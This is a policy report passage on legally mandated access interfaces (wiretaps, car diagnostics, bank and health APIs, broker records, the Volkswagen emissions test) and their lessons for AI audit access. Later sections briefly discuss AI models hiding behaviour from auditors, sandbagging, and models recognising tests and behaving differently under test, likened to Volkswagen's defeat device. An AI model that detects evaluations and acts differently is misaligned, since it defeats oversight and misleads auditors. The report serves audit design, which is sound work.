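For more than thirty years, laws in other industries have required companies to build access for outsiders. Police intercept calls through equipment that phone companies must have ready, mechanics read fault codes through a socket under the dashboard, and budgeting apps collect bank balances through an API. Legislators, regulators and industry divided the technical choices differently under each law, and most of these laws are old enough to have produced results.

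### Wiretaps

By the early 1990s, digital switches and mobile phones were making it harder for American police to tap a line. US Congress' *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994), known as CALEA, therefore requires telecommunications carriers to be able to do four things when a court authorises a wiretap:

- isolate one subscriber's communications so that the government can intercept them and nobody else's
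- isolate the data about each call, such as the number dialled
- deliver both in a form that the government can transmit to its own premises
- do all this unobtrusively, while protecting the privacy of other people's communications

These duties describe what a carrier must be able to do. The Act gives law enforcement agencies no authority to require a specific design or to stop a carrier from adopting a new service. Under a safe harbour, a carrier that follows a published industry standard counts as compliant. If no standard exists, the carrier must still meet the four duties.

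Anyone who thinks a standard is deficient can ask the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the communications regulator, to set a new one. Congress required the FCC's standard to use cost-effective methods, protect communications that the police have no authority to intercept, and encourage new technology, but it did not choose between technical options itself.

Industry published its standard, J-STD-025, in December 1997. The FBI and the Justice Department asked the FCC to require nine more capabilities, while privacy groups complained that the standard already gave the police too much access. The FCC accepted six of the nine in 1999, but a federal appeals court threw out four of those a year later because the FCC had not properly explained how they met the Act's criteria, including those on cost and privacy. In 2002 the FCC restored all four with a fuller explanation. The basic standard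 stayed in force during the dispute, which delayed only the extra capabilities.

CALEA has adapted fairly well to new technology. It allows the FCC to extend its duties to any service that replaces a substantial part of local telephone service, and in 2005 the FCC used this clause to cover broadband and many internet phone services. Carriers can comply with the FCC's rule by following the "current version" of J-STD-025, so the FCC doesn't have to change the rule when the standard is updated. But the Act excludes electronic messaging services, and a carrier doesn't have to decrypt a message unless it provided the encryption and holds the key. Much private communication has since moved to encrypted apps that the Act doesn't cover.

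Security has been the Act's main weakness. According to an FCC order (2025), it emerged in September 2024 that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, had infiltrated at least eight American communications companies. That November, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that the hackers had copied some information covered by court-ordered surveillance requests. Press reports said the hackers had reached the systems that carriers use for wiretaps.

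Cisco, which makes network equipment, found that the hackers had mostly used stolen login details to enter its devices, so they may not have got in through the wiretap systems. But CALEA requires every carrier to keep an interception capability ready, and a system that reveals whom the police are watching is an obvious target for a foreign intelligence service.

The Act's security clause covers only part of this danger. It requires carriers to ensure that nobody can activate an interception on their premises without lawful authorization and the involvement of an employee. In January 2025 the FCC interpreted the clause as a duty to secure whole networks against unlawful access. It withdrew that interpretation in November, calling it legally erroneous and ineffective, according to TLP's *FCC Releases Adopted Order on Reconsideration Rescinding the CALEA Declaratory Ruling* (2025). The FCC preferred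 to work with carriers to improve their security. In a dissent, *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025), Gomez argued that the breach had shown how few incentives companies have to fix such vulnerabilities.

### Car diagnostics

California wrote much more detailed rules when it required cars to monitor their own emission controls. Under rules that the state's air regulator adopted in 1990, all new cars from model year 1996 had to have a second-generation on-board diagnostic system, or OBD-II. The system turns on a warning light when a part fails and stores a code that any mechanic can read with a standard tool. For example, the code P0301 means a misfire in cylinder 1 on every make of car.

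The rules specify the shape of the socket, the messages and the codes. SAE International, an engineering society in which carmakers take part, writes the standards for these, and the regulation refers to particular editions. The regulator's staff meet manufacturers and review the rules about every two years.

This arrangement kept the rules workable, but changes were still slow. Each standard code occupied two bytes, and the supply began to run out as carmakers added hybrid engines and new emission controls. At one count, 7,753 engine and transmission codes were in use and 3,510 remained. Carmakers raised the problem during a 2015 update of the rules. They later proposed a protocol with three-byte codes themselves, according to the California Air Resources Board's *Public Hearing to Consider the Proposed Revisions to the On-Board Diagnostic System* (2021). The state approved the change in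 November 2022, allowed it from model year 2023 and required it from 2027, twelve years after the 2015 update.

The staff report for the 2021 proposal includes an economic assessment and a chapter on regulatory alternatives. It estimates that the changes would add $0.67 to the price of a new car from a large manufacturer and $7.37 to one from a small manufacturer. These estimates made the proposal easier to judge than the access clauses in recent AI laws, which came with no such figures.

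The equipment that reads the codes also has to change, so a company can comply with a new interface rule before inspectors are able to use the interface. Some Volvo and Mack trucks have used the new protocol since model year 2024, before certified test tools were on sale. Until the tools arrive, the state counts these trucks as having passed the diagnostic test, according to the California Air Resources Board's *SAE J1979-2 Guidance*.

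A federal rule reproduced by J. J. Keller (2026) requires vehicles from model year 2027 to meet California's 2022 requirements. This means carmakers don't have to build two systems, but it ties the national rule to one version of a state's regulation.

Auto Innovators (2022), the carmakers' trade association, argued that the rules keep companies from developing some technologies that might reduce emissions, because the diagnostic system can't monitor them. The association has an interest in lighter rules, but the problem is plausible, since a rule that specifies how to monitor every part gives companies a reason to choose parts that are easy to monitor. In a later letter, the association said that most of California's latest changes relaxed requirements that had proved infeasible in the time allowed (Alliance for Automotive Innovation, 2025).

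Electric cars have no exhaust, so California wrote a separate rule for their data. The text from the California Air Resources Board specifies the July 2016 edition of the same connector standard and a new set of messages. The connector has thus stayed in use while the messages sent through it have changed several times. Carmakers say that federal law bars the state from enforcing the wider package that includes the electric-car rule, so whether the state can enforce the rule is in dispute.

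### A platform that didn't exist

In November 2020, voters in Massachusetts approved a law that required a new interface without specifying who would design it. Many cars now use telematics, which sends data to the manufacturer over the mobile network. Independent repair shops feared that dealers would get this data and they would not.

The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to Enhance, Update and Protect the 2013 Motor Vehicle Right* requires any car with telematics, starting with model year 2022, to have an "inter-operable, standardized and open access platform". The owner must be able to see all repair data in a mobile app and share it with a repair shop, which can also send the car commands needed for a repair. An owner or repair shop can claim $10,000 or triple damages, whichever is greater, for each denial of access.

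The law requires standardisation but doesn't name a standard or a body to write one. The only task it gives the Attorney General is to draft a notice for car buyers. Manufacturers may control access to the diagnostic system only through a scheme that is the same for all makes and run by an organisation independent of them, but the law doesn't establish that organisation. The law came from a ballot initiative, so voters could only accept or reject the text, and no agency had to compare technical options first.

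The first model year 2022 cars went on sale about three months after the vote. In a court filing, the Massachusetts Attorney General (2022) said that Kia and Subaru had switched off telematics in model year 2022 cars sold in the state, Kia from February 2021 and Subaru from June 2021. The Attorney General treated this as proof that companies could comply. They could in a narrow sense, because the law requires the platform only in cars that use telematics. But independent shops got no wireless data from those cars, and owners lost any other services that relied on the connection.

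Carmakers had already sued, arguing that the state law conflicted with federal safety law. On 13 June 2023, shortly after Massachusetts announced that it would start enforcing the law, the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA (2023), agreed with them in a letter to 22 manufacturers. It warned that someone who could send commands remotely might take control of the steering or brakes of many cars at once. It added that switching off telematics would not solve the problem, because the connection helps emergency services find crashed cars and lets some manufacturers fix safety faults remotely.

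Ten weeks later, in a letter of 22 August, NHTSA changed its position and accepted that a manufacturer could satisfy both laws by giving repair shops wireless access only from close to the car, such as by Bluetooth. An attacker would then have to be near each car, which makes a mass attack much harder. In the same letter, sent more than two years after the law's start date, NHTSA wrote that the platform was "not immediately available" and that manufacturers might need a reasonable time to build it.

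The compromise also gives up part of what the shops wanted. In the telematics chapter of *Closing Shop* (Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly, 2026), a repairer describes phoning a customer as soon as a warning light comes on, with the parts already ordered. Bluetooth can't alert the shop while the car is still on the road. *Closing Shop*, a report by right-to-repair campaigners, maintains that manufacturers still deny independent shops this data six years after the vote.

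A federal judge rejected the carmakers' challenge in February 2025. The judge found that the trade association lacked standing to sue for all its members and had not shown that the law obstructed federal policy, according to MLex's *US automakers fail to get Massachusetts right-to-repair law blocked* (2025). Law360's *Alliance for Automotive Innovation v. Andrea Joy Campbell* reports that the ruling rested on a narrow reading of what the law requires.

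On appeal, the association argued that the law lets manufacturers control access only through a standardised platform and that, since none exists, it effectively bans security controls. One judge called this "a very good point", according to *First Circuit Appears Skeptical About Aspects of Mass. Data Law* (Bigelow, 2026). At the hearing in February 2026, the judges urged both sides to look for a technical solution through mediation. The Attorney General declined, partly because the office can't amend the statute. The court had not ruled by August, according to *Automotive Right to Repair Proceeds Cautiously While Awaiting First Circuit Decision* (National Law Review, 2026), and there was no sign of a decision by early December.

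Maine's voters approved a similar law in 2023, but the state then asked a working group how to carry it out. In April 2026 the state created a commission to oversee compliance, required manufacturers to give independent shops the same data as authorised dealers, and moved the deadline for the platform to September 2027. A congressional committee removed the wireless-data provisions from a federal repair bill in May 2026.

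### Bank accounts

When the EU regulated access to bank data, budgeting and payment apps already had a working method, called screen scraping. The customer gave an app the password for online banking, and the app logged in as the customer and copied what it needed from the web pages. Banks objected that they couldn't tell the app from the customer and that the app could see everything in the account. The alternative was a dedicated interface built by the bank, but the app companies feared that banks might build bad ones because they compete with the apps.

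The second Payment Services Directive, adopted in November 2015, gave licensed apps a right of access with the customer's consent, but it didn't settle the dispute over how they would get that access. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates national bank supervisors, had to draft the technical standards and analyse their costs and benefits. Its consultation drew 224 responses.

In February 2017, the EBA proposed letting each bank either build a dedicated interface or adapt its customer website so that apps could identify themselves. The proposal would end anonymous screen scraping and require a dedicated interface to be as reliable and fast as the service for the bank's own customers. The European Commission accepted most of the draft but wanted apps to be able to fall back on the customer website whenever a dedicated interface failed.

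The EBA objected in June. Banks would have to pay for two access routes, it argued, and would have less reason to invest in good APIs. It also doubted that a fallback would be more reliable, since a fault could affect both routes. The final rules, which applied from September 2019, combined the two positions. Every bank with a dedicated interface needed a fallback unless its national regulator granted an exemption. To get one, the bank had to show that:

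- the interface met the performance rules
- app companies had been able to test it and were satisfied with its design
- they had used it widely for at least three months
- the bank fixed problems without undue delay

An app could presume that an interface had broken down if five requests in a row got no reply within 30 seconds. A bank that was exempt from building a fallback lost the exemption if it failed to meet the conditions for more than two consecutive weeks, and it then had two months to build one. A bank could therefore avoid the cost of a fallback by building an interface that its competitors found good enough, and the competitors' experience counted as evidence of the interface's quality.

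The rules left the design of the API to industry, so several groups of banks wrote different specifications. Apps that operated across Europe had to support many variations. Some banks also added unnecessary steps for customers, and in 2020 the EBA published an opinion on which of these were illegal obstacles. In Britain, the competition authority instead ordered the nine largest banks to adopt a common API standard.

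The newer EU law moves further towards dedicated interfaces. In June 2023, the Commission proposed making them the rule and ending the duty to keep a permanent fallback. Negotiators settled the text in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 17 April. Banks must maintain a dedicated interface, with certain exceptions, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. The law still provides for fallbacks. Mondaq's *EU reaches compromise on PSD3 and PSR* reports that the EBA must write standards on performance, uptime and "fallback mechanisms".

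The law will apply 21 months after it enters into force. In April 2026, Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026) predicted that the law would be published by early summer, while the software vendor Finologee expects publication in the second half of the year. On these estimates, the law would start to apply between spring and autumn 2028. By then the 2019 rules will have been in use for nearly nine years.

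### Health records

The US rule on health records names a standard and provides a way to replace it. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 required developers of certified record software to offer APIs that let others use health information "without special effort". Congress let the health department's technology office (ONC) choose the technology.

ONC chose FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard from the nonprofit HL7. FHIR divides a medical record into small units, such as an allergy or a test result, each with fixed fields. An app that a patient has authorised can request all of that patient's blood-pressure readings and get them in the same format from any developer's software. Companies used FHIR before the rule. Apple, for example, had used it since 2018 to import hospital records into iPhones.

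In its 2019 proposal, ONC asked for public comments on four options for which releases of the standard to adopt: Release 2 alone, Release 2 with Release 3, Release 2 with Release 4, and Release 4 alone. Release 2 was in wide use, but Release 4 was the first with parts that HL7 had promised to keep compatible with later versions. Most commenters preferred Release 4 alone, and ONC chose it in a rule published in May 2020. Developers had to supply the API to their customers by the end of 2022.

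A federal regulation that makes a private standard compulsory can refer only to a particular edition, so each new edition would normally require new rulemaking. ONC's Standards Version Advancement Process gets round this in four steps:

1. HL7 or another body publishes a new version of a standard that the regulation names.
2. ONC invites public comments on whether to approve it.
3. The head of ONC approves the version for voluntary use.
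4. A developer that wants to use it tells ONC and its customers, then updates its certified software.

The old version stays valid until ONC changes the regulation, so nobody has to upgrade in the meantime. This protects small developers from constant change, but app makers may have to support two versions at once. The process works only for successors to a standard that the regulation already names. If a different technology replaced FHIR, ONC would have to write a new rule.

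In January 2024, ONC issued a rule that raised the minimum by requiring a larger set of health data from January 2026. The rule kept FHIR Release 4 as the basic format, much as cars have kept the same socket while the messages sent through it have changed.

### Conditions behind the rules that worked

Four of these five laws produced interfaces that outsiders use every day, although the quality of the European bank interfaces varied. Five cases are too few to show which condition explains the difference, but the Massachusetts law lacked several features that recur in the others, most visibly enough time to build the interface.

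| Law | Adopted | First date by which companies had to comply | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALEA | October 1994 | June 2000, after an extension | 5 years 8 months |
| California's OBD-II rules | 1990 | Model year 1996 | About 5 years |
| Massachusetts vehicle-data law | November 2020 | Model year 2022, on sale from February 2021 | 3 months |
| Second Payment Services Directive | November 2015 | September 2019 | 3 years 10 months |
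| Health-record APIs | December 2016 | December 2022 | 6 years |

In the four successful cases, much of this time went into writing or choosing a specification, which engineers could then follow instead of guessing what a court would accept. By contrast, the Massachusetts law set the deadline before anyone had started on the specification.

In the wiretap and health-data cases, federal agencies also had the authority to settle technical disputes. The FCC could replace a deficient wiretap standard, and ONC could approve a new version of the FHIR health-data standard. When carmakers and Massachusetts disagreed about remote commands, a workable answer came from letters between lawyers, but the state's Attorney General could not write it into the statute.

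None of the four laws left the specification entirely to legislators. CALEA kept the police out of design decisions, and California took its fault codes from an engineering society. Companies that take part in specifying an interface can slow changes or steer them towards what suits them, but carmakers were also the first to notice that the fault-code standard was running out of room for new codes.

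Several rules also measure outsiders' access against the access a company gives people it has reason to serve well. A European bank must serve apps as well as it serves its own online customers, and Maine requires the same access as authorised dealers get. The EU's clause on access to AI models likewise uses the access of the provider's own employees as the standard. Such a standard is easier to enforce against a bank, because anyone with an account can compare the speed of its website with that of its API, whereas outsiders can't easily find out what an AI developer's staff are able to do.

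### Why an audit is harder to specify

These interfaces carry data that a drafter can list and define in advance, such as the number and duration of a call, the balance of an account, or the result of a blood test. A tester can then check whether the interface returns each field correctly.

An auditor searching for hidden behaviour in an AI model doesn't know in advance which measurement will reveal it. The most effective method differed between the sandbagging game of 2025 and *AuditBench* a year later, so an interface built around the first result might not have supported the best method in the second. California took twelve years to replace its fault codes, far longer than a frontier model stays in use.

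A fixed interface can also miss faults. The car socket reports only those that the manufacturer's software looks for. Volkswagen's diesel cars had the required socket, but researchers exposed their excess emissions by measuring the exhaust on the road. Similarly, a developer could supply every signal in a specification, and the model could still have a fault that none of those signals covers.

Users of the older interfaces usually notice when something is wrong. A budgeting app can detect that a request has failed if it waits 30 seconds for a balance, and a customer can see that a balance is out of date. But if a company substitutes a different AI model, an auditor may still get plausible activations and not notice the change. Counting five failed requests is therefore a reasonable way to test a bank's API, but measuring speed and uptime alone can't show that an auditor has access to the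 right model.

A carmaker also spreads the cost of a new protocol over millions of cars, so it can be as low as $0.67 per car. A frontier developer may deal with only a few auditors a year, each of whom wants to run different operations. Letting them work on the company's servers could cost less than building a standard product.

The experience with hackers under CALEA also applies to AI audits, but AI developers can limit the risk in a way that carriers cannot. Carriers must keep their wiretap capability ready because police may need it at any hour. Most audits have an end date, so a developer can close the auditor's accounts afterwards. A law that required a permanently open channel to a model's weights would give hackers a constant target, with little benefit to an auditor who comes once a year.

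The precedents are most applicable to audits that use well-defined data. Logs of an AI agent's actions could have standard fields for the time, the tool and the model version, and an API could return word probabilities in a fixed format. After the Hugging Face breach, standardized logs might have helped the investigators see that OpenAI's first set of transcripts was incomplete. The investigators would still have had to work out what the agents were trying to do.

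## Earlier rules that fixed a technology, a test or access to source code

The successful laws on wiretaps, car diagnostics, bank accounts and health records left most of the specification to regulators and engineers. In other laws, lawmakers made the technical choice themselves. Utah wrote one kind of cryptography into a statute, American law in effect required a particular filter on new coal plants, and the EU tested every new type of car with the same laboratory routine. A law that required auditors to have access to an API or model weights would also fix a technical choice.

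### Utah's digital signatures

In March 1995, Utah became the first state to enact a comprehensive law on digital signatures. A digital signature isn't a picture of someone's handwriting. It depends on a pair of linked keys, one that the signer keeps private and one that anyone can look up. The method works as follows, according to Biddle (1996), in *Misplaced Priorities*:

1. The buyer's software calculates a hash of the contract and encrypts it with the buyer's private key. The result is the signature.
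2. The seller's software decrypts the signature with the buyer's public key and compares it with its own hash of the contract. If they match, nobody has altered the text, and the signer had the buyer's private key.
3. The seller looks up a certificate confirming that the public key belongs to the buyer. A certification authority issues it after checking the buyer's identity.
4. The seller checks that nobody has revoked the certificate, for instance because a thief has the private key.

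Under the Utah Act, a digital signature met any legal requirement for a signature if a state-licensed authority had issued the certificate and the signer intended to sign, unless the recipient knew of a problem with the key. In a dispute, the court had to presume that the signature belonged to the person named in the certificate. Certification authorities could operate without a licence, and other electronic marks could still count as signatures under older law, but the presumption didn't cover those marks or signatures certified by unlicensed authorities.

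The best argument for the Act was legal certainty, because companies were unsure whether a court would accept a digital signature or who would pay if someone forged one. In *Washington's Electronic Authentication Act*, Melling defended a similar law in Washington state, arguing that such a law can set default rules that the parties may replace by contract. He was replying to Biddle's *Legislating Market Winners* (1997), which urged lawmakers to remove specific legal barriers and leave the rest to the market.

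Deseret News' *Utah Law Making Digital Waves Around World* reported in 1996 that governments from Oregon to Germany had used the Act as a model. Few people used the signatures, however. *The Emperor's New Clothes* (Winn, 2001) reports that by early 2001 the number of internet contracts that relied on such certificates was trivial and possibly zero. It cites a trade report that found that VeriSign, a leading supplier, had installed more than 25,000 certificates for financial institutions' servers since 1998 but only about 345 for clients.

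Online shoppers paid by credit card instead, under rules that already dealt with fraud. Signing was also riskier for them. *Misplaced Priorities* points out that people who carelessly let a thief get their private key faced potentially unlimited losses under the Utah Act. Federal law limited a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. The same cryptography succeeded in SSL, the system behind the padlock in a web browser. SSL checked a website's certificate and encrypted card numbers without asking the shopper to sign anything.

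Congress took the opposite approach in June 2000 with the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act, known as E-SIGN, which makes electronic signatures generally valid whatever technology they use. Under the U.S. Code, a state may adopt a uniform law on electronic transactions or write its own alternative requirements, but these may not "require, or accord greater legal status or effect to" a specific technology. This barred states from favouring a technology, as Utah had done, as well as from requiring one.

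Windley (2005), in *Erasing the Digital Signature Law*, wrote that nobody was using the Utah Act and suggested that the state issue a digital signature with every driving licence. The legislature instead repealed the Act, effective May 2006. The National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20* attributes the repeal to the technology-neutral laws of 2000 and the failure of the Act's technology to catch on in Utah.

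The Act probably didn't cause that failure, since few people elsewhere used the signatures either. It gave companies legal certainty about a product their customers didn't want. An access requirement is less likely to fail this way, because developers must provide access whether or not there is a market for it. The presumption is a more relevant warning, because a law that presumed API access was adequate would give developers a reason to offer only an API, even to an auditor who needed to retrain the model.

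E-SIGN's neutrality is also hard to copy. Winn explains that under the uniform state law, whoever wants to enforce an electronic contract has to prove that the other party signed it. A business that picks an unreliable signature method therefore risks its own money. In an AI audit, the developer often picks the access method and may benefit if it is weak. A neutral access rule would give developers a similar reason to choose well only if they had to prove that the access was sufficient.

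E-SIGN does let states specify a technology for their own purchases. A government that buys AI systems could likewise put detailed access terms in its contracts without imposing them on every developer.

### Scrubbers on new coal plants

In 1971, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited new coal-fired power plants to 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat in the fuel. A plant could comply by burning low-sulphur coal, much of which came from western states, or by installing a scrubber, which removes sulphur from the exhaust gas.

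The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977 added a second test, which required new plants to cut their emissions by a set percentage compared with burning untreated fuel. The EPA set this at 90 per cent in 1979, or 70 per cent for plants that emitted less than 0.6 pounds. In practice, new coal plants needed scrubbers to comply, although the rule didn't name them.

Suppose one plant burns coal that would release 7 pounds untreated. A scrubber that removes 90 per cent cuts this to 0.7 pounds, which is legal. A second plant whose coal releases 0.7 pounds untreated pollutes as much as the first, but it breaks the rule until it installs a scrubber.

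In *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler argued that the rule protected eastern producers of high-sulphur coal, who feared losing customers to western mines and had found allies among environmental groups. The rule also made new plants more expensive, which gave power companies a reason to keep older, dirtier ones running. On their account, it could make the air dirtier in some regions.

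In 1990, Congress dropped the percentage requirement from the Act and created a market in emission permits, which began in 1995. Each permit covered one ton of sulphur dioxide, and a plant could install a scrubber, change its coal or buy more permits.

David Popp's *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (2003) used patents and data from individual plants to compare innovation under the two systems. The number of scrubber patents peaked before permit trading began, which supports the defenders of the older rule. That rule had guaranteed a market for scrubbers, which encouraged inventors to work on them. But the patents from before 1990 mainly made scrubbers cheaper to run, with little sign that they improved sulphur removal, while patents from the 1990s did improve it.

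The incentives explain the difference. Under the old rule, a plant that would emit 100,000 tons a year untreated had to remove 90,000 and gained nothing by removing more. Under permit trading, a scrubber that removed 95 per cent instead of 90 saved the plant 5,000 permits a year, worth $750,000 at an illustrative price of $150 each.

A law that required developers to provide word probabilities through an API could have a similar effect. Developers would look for cheaper ways to supply the probabilities, but would have no legal reason to build anything that gave auditors more information. A stricter rule for new models could also encourage companies to keep older ones in service. The EU's exemption for older high-risk systems already creates this risk.

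Because instruments can measure sulphur dioxide in tons, Congress could limit total emissions and let companies choose how to meet the limit. That approach worked for sulphur, but it isn't available for audits because nobody has an equivalent unit for how much an auditor can find out.

### Broker records that nobody could rewrite

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or themselves, to keep business records. Its examiners use these records to look for fraud. Firms usually kept them on paper or microfilm until 1993, when the SEC proposed allowing optical disks, on which a laser records data permanently.

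Several firms objected that the proposal left out other technologies. The final rule of February 1997, described in the SEC's *Reporting Requirements for Brokers or Dealers*, allowed any electronic medium that kept records in a "non-rewriteable, non-erasable format". The rule was functional on paper, but a firm that wanted to use anything other than optical disks had to give 90 days' notice. The requirement to put a serial number on each unit of storage also made sense mainly for disks. KMWorld's *SEC rule changes* concluded that the rule still effectively limited firms to optical storage.

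The SEC later interpreted the rule more broadly. Its *Electronic Storage of Broker-Dealer Records* (2003) allowed ordinary magnetic disks if built-in hardware and software codes stopped anyone from overwriting a record. Passwords weren't enough, nor was a digital fingerprint that revealed a change without preserving the original. In 2019, the SEC accepted systems that relied on software alone.

These interpretations didn't solve the main problem. Firms ran their businesses on systems that changed with every trade, then copied the records into a second, locked system that they used only to comply with the rule. According to the SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022), even the agency's examiners seldom asked for the locked copies, which were harder to search, unless they suspected that someone had altered a record.

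In October 2022, the SEC added an alternative. A firm may now use a system that allows changes, provided that it keeps a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion and can recreate the original record. Firms had to comply with the amended rule from May 2023. The SEC used these cost estimates:

| System | Cost to build | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Locked storage, large firm | $10 million | $1.2 million |
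| Audit trail, large firm | $1 million | $120,000 |
| Audit trail, small firm | $100,000 | $12,000 |

On these figures, ten years of locked storage would cost a large firm $22 million, compared with $2.2 million for an audit trail. The figures for locked storage come from trade associations that wanted the rule changed, so they may be too high. Most large firms had systems that could meet the new test without a complete rebuild.

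The trade associations had asked for a looser duty to have "appropriate systems and controls" that would keep records authentic and reliable. The SEC refused because this standard describes how a firm should design its system and gives examiners no specific result to test. With an audit trail, an examiner can pick a record that someone has changed and ask for the original. Some firms complained that the new audit-trail option still wasn't technology-neutral, but it lets them use any technology that can produce the original.

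This is the strongest defence of a specific rule among the five cases, and it also applies to the logs of AI agents. A law could require developers to reproduce any agent's transcript in its original form, along with a record of every deletion. An auditor could check this in an afternoon. The rule wouldn't ensure that the developer had logged everything, and a similar test for access to a model is much harder to write. If an auditor finds no hidden behaviour, that may be because there is none or because the access was too limited.

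The 1997 rule also required each firm that kept some records only in electronic form to find an outside party that could download them and would promise to help the SEC if the firm didn't. In 2021, the SEC proposed to abolish this requirement, partly because giving an outsider access increased the risk of hacking and leaked trade secrets. Some commenters replied that independent access to the records gave firms a reason to cooperate. The final rule lets a firm choose either an outside party or one of its own executives. Choosing an executive protects the firm's secrets but leaves the SEC without independent access if the firm obstructs an investigation.

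Cloud computing caused another problem. The SEC requires any company that holds a broker's records to make its own commitments, including one to hand over complete copies. Cloud providers said they couldn't promise this because their customers controlled the records. The SEC wrote a version for them in which they promise to help officials as far as they can and not to obstruct them. The same difficulty could arise when an AI developer rents its servers and the law assumes that one company controls both the model and the machines.

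The SEC took 25 years to move from the first electronic rule to the audit trail, but as a regulator it could reinterpret its own text in the meantime. Officials have much less room to fix technical terms that a legislature has written into a statute, as Massachusetts did with its vehicle-data platform.

### Source code without a subpoena

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, proposed Regulation Automated Trading in November 2015. Many firms on these markets use software to place their orders, and a fault can do great damage quickly. In 2012, faulty software cost Knight Capital, a stock-trading firm, more than $400 million in under an hour.

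The proposed Regulation AT would have required certain trading firms to keep a repository of their source code, with a history of who had changed it, when and why. The code would have counted as an ordinary business record, which CFTC and Justice Department officials could inspect on request without a subpoena. A subpoena is a formal demand that the recipient can challenge in court before handing anything over.

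The CFTC argued that investigators need the code to reconstruct what went wrong. But a trading firm's code contains its strategies, which are often its most valuable asset. Firms feared that hackers would steal the code from government computers, or that officials would take what they had learned to a competitor. J. Christopher Giancarlo, then a CFTC commissioner, objected most to dropping the subpoena requirement, which he saw as a basic protection for property owners.

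In November 2016, the CFTC offered a compromise. Its staff would need either a subpoena or a "special call", a demand that the commissioners would have to approve. Giancarlo dissented because a special call would still let the agency avoid a subpoena. He became the CFTC's acting chairman in January 2017, and the agency never adopted the proposal.

The CFTC formally withdrew its proposed Regulation AT in 2020 and that December adopted three general principles that apply to exchanges instead of trading firms. An exchange must have rules to prevent and detect disruptions from electronic trading, must subject orders to risk controls before they reach the market, and must tell the CFTC promptly about significant disruptions. None of the principles gives officials access to source code, though the CFTC can still subpoena it.

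Regulation AT never took effect, so nobody knows whether inspections would have prevented a crash or leaked a trading strategy. Its failure doesn't prove that the idea was unworkable, because a change of leadership also contributed. The dispute was as much about procedure as about technology. An access clause for AI may therefore meet less resistance if officials have to give reasons, as they do under the EU's AI Act, and if the company can object before it hands over its secrets.

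The sensitivity of source code also depends on what the code does. From 1997, the SEC's record-keeping rule let brokers place source code with an outside party as one way to guarantee access to their electronic records. That code only helped officials read stored files and revealed no trading strategy. A law on AI audits that says only "source code" could cover anything from a program that formats logs to the software that trains a frontier model.

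The comparison with trading firms is weak in two respects. A trading firm's code largely determines how its software behaves, whereas an AI model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, so an auditor would learn less from the code alone. Auditors can also often work on the developer's servers, which avoids creating the government copy that trading firms feared.

### The emissions test that Volkswagen's cars recognised

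Until 2017, the EU measured the emissions of new types of car with a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle. The car stood on rollers while a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds for about 20 minutes. The United States also tested cars in a laboratory but used a different pattern. A fixed test is cheap and treats every manufacturer alike, and regulators can repeat it if someone disputes the result.

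A fixed test is also easy to recognise. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars monitored signs such as speed, air pressure, how long the engine had been running, and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is tested on rollers. When these signs matched a test, the software turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, it reduced them, and the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides.

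Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap without seeing any of the software. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, had commissioned them to test three diesel cars on American roads with portable equipment. In May 2014, they reported that one Volkswagen's emissions were 15 to 35 times the US limit and another's were 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it.

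The road tests revealed the excess emissions but not their cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, which didn't fix the emissions. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after American regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 diesel models. The company said about 11 million cars worldwide had the deceptive software.

The European Commission had begun work on a road test in 2011, before the scandal, because its own scientists had measured a similar gap between laboratory and road emissions. The EU adopted the test in 2016 and applied it to new types of car from September 2017. In the test, a car carries portable equipment that measures its emissions while it drives for 90 to 120 minutes in towns, on country roads and on motorways. The EU at first allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, which for a diesel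 car meant 168 milligrams per kilometre instead of 80. It later reduced this to 1.43 times the limit, or about 114 milligrams.

The Volkswagen case shows the risk of writing a particular set of tests into AI audit law. A developer could train a model on the published questions, and some models already recognise tests on their own. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect the test, but a model might learn to behave differently in tests without its developer intending it, so punishing deception wouldn't be enough.

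The Volkswagen case also supports Cen and Alur's argument for query access, because the researchers found the excess emissions without the software's source code. The closest equivalent of a road test for a chatbot is querying it through an anonymous customer account.

But the researchers already knew which gas to measure and had a legal limit to compare it with. An auditor looking for an unknown fault in a chatbot has neither advantage, and observing real use could mean reading customers' private conversations. The EU also kept a fixed laboratory test, with a new and more realistic driving cycle, because identical conditions make cars comparable. Regulators could similarly use standard tests to compare AI models, as long as auditors also have the access to run tests that the developer hasn't seen.

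## Drafting access rules for technology that keeps changing

Volkswagen set out to defeat the EU's emissions test, but an access requirement can fail without any deceit, because its wording stays fixed while developers build their systems in new ways. The phrase "source code" in the EU's AI Act is an example.

### What source code reveals

Programmers write the behaviour of conventional software into its source code. If a bank's lending program takes 20 points off the scores of applicants from certain postcodes, a line of code does the subtraction, and an auditor who finds that line can see which applicants lose points and how many. The change history may also show who added the line and when.

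In a neural network, training determines most of the behaviour. Take a very small hiring model:

score = *w*₁ × years of experience + *w*₂ × sex + *b*

Here, sex is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The source code contains the formula, and training sets the weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b*. If *w*₂ is 0, the model ignores sex. If it is −5, every woman loses five points. The code is identical in both cases, so an auditor who has only the code can't tell them apart.

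A frontier model has billions of weights, and usually no single one corresponds to a trait such as sex, so even an auditor who has the weights must run experiments. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that traditional software auditing assumes the auditor can inspect the code, but that this isn't possible with many AI systems.

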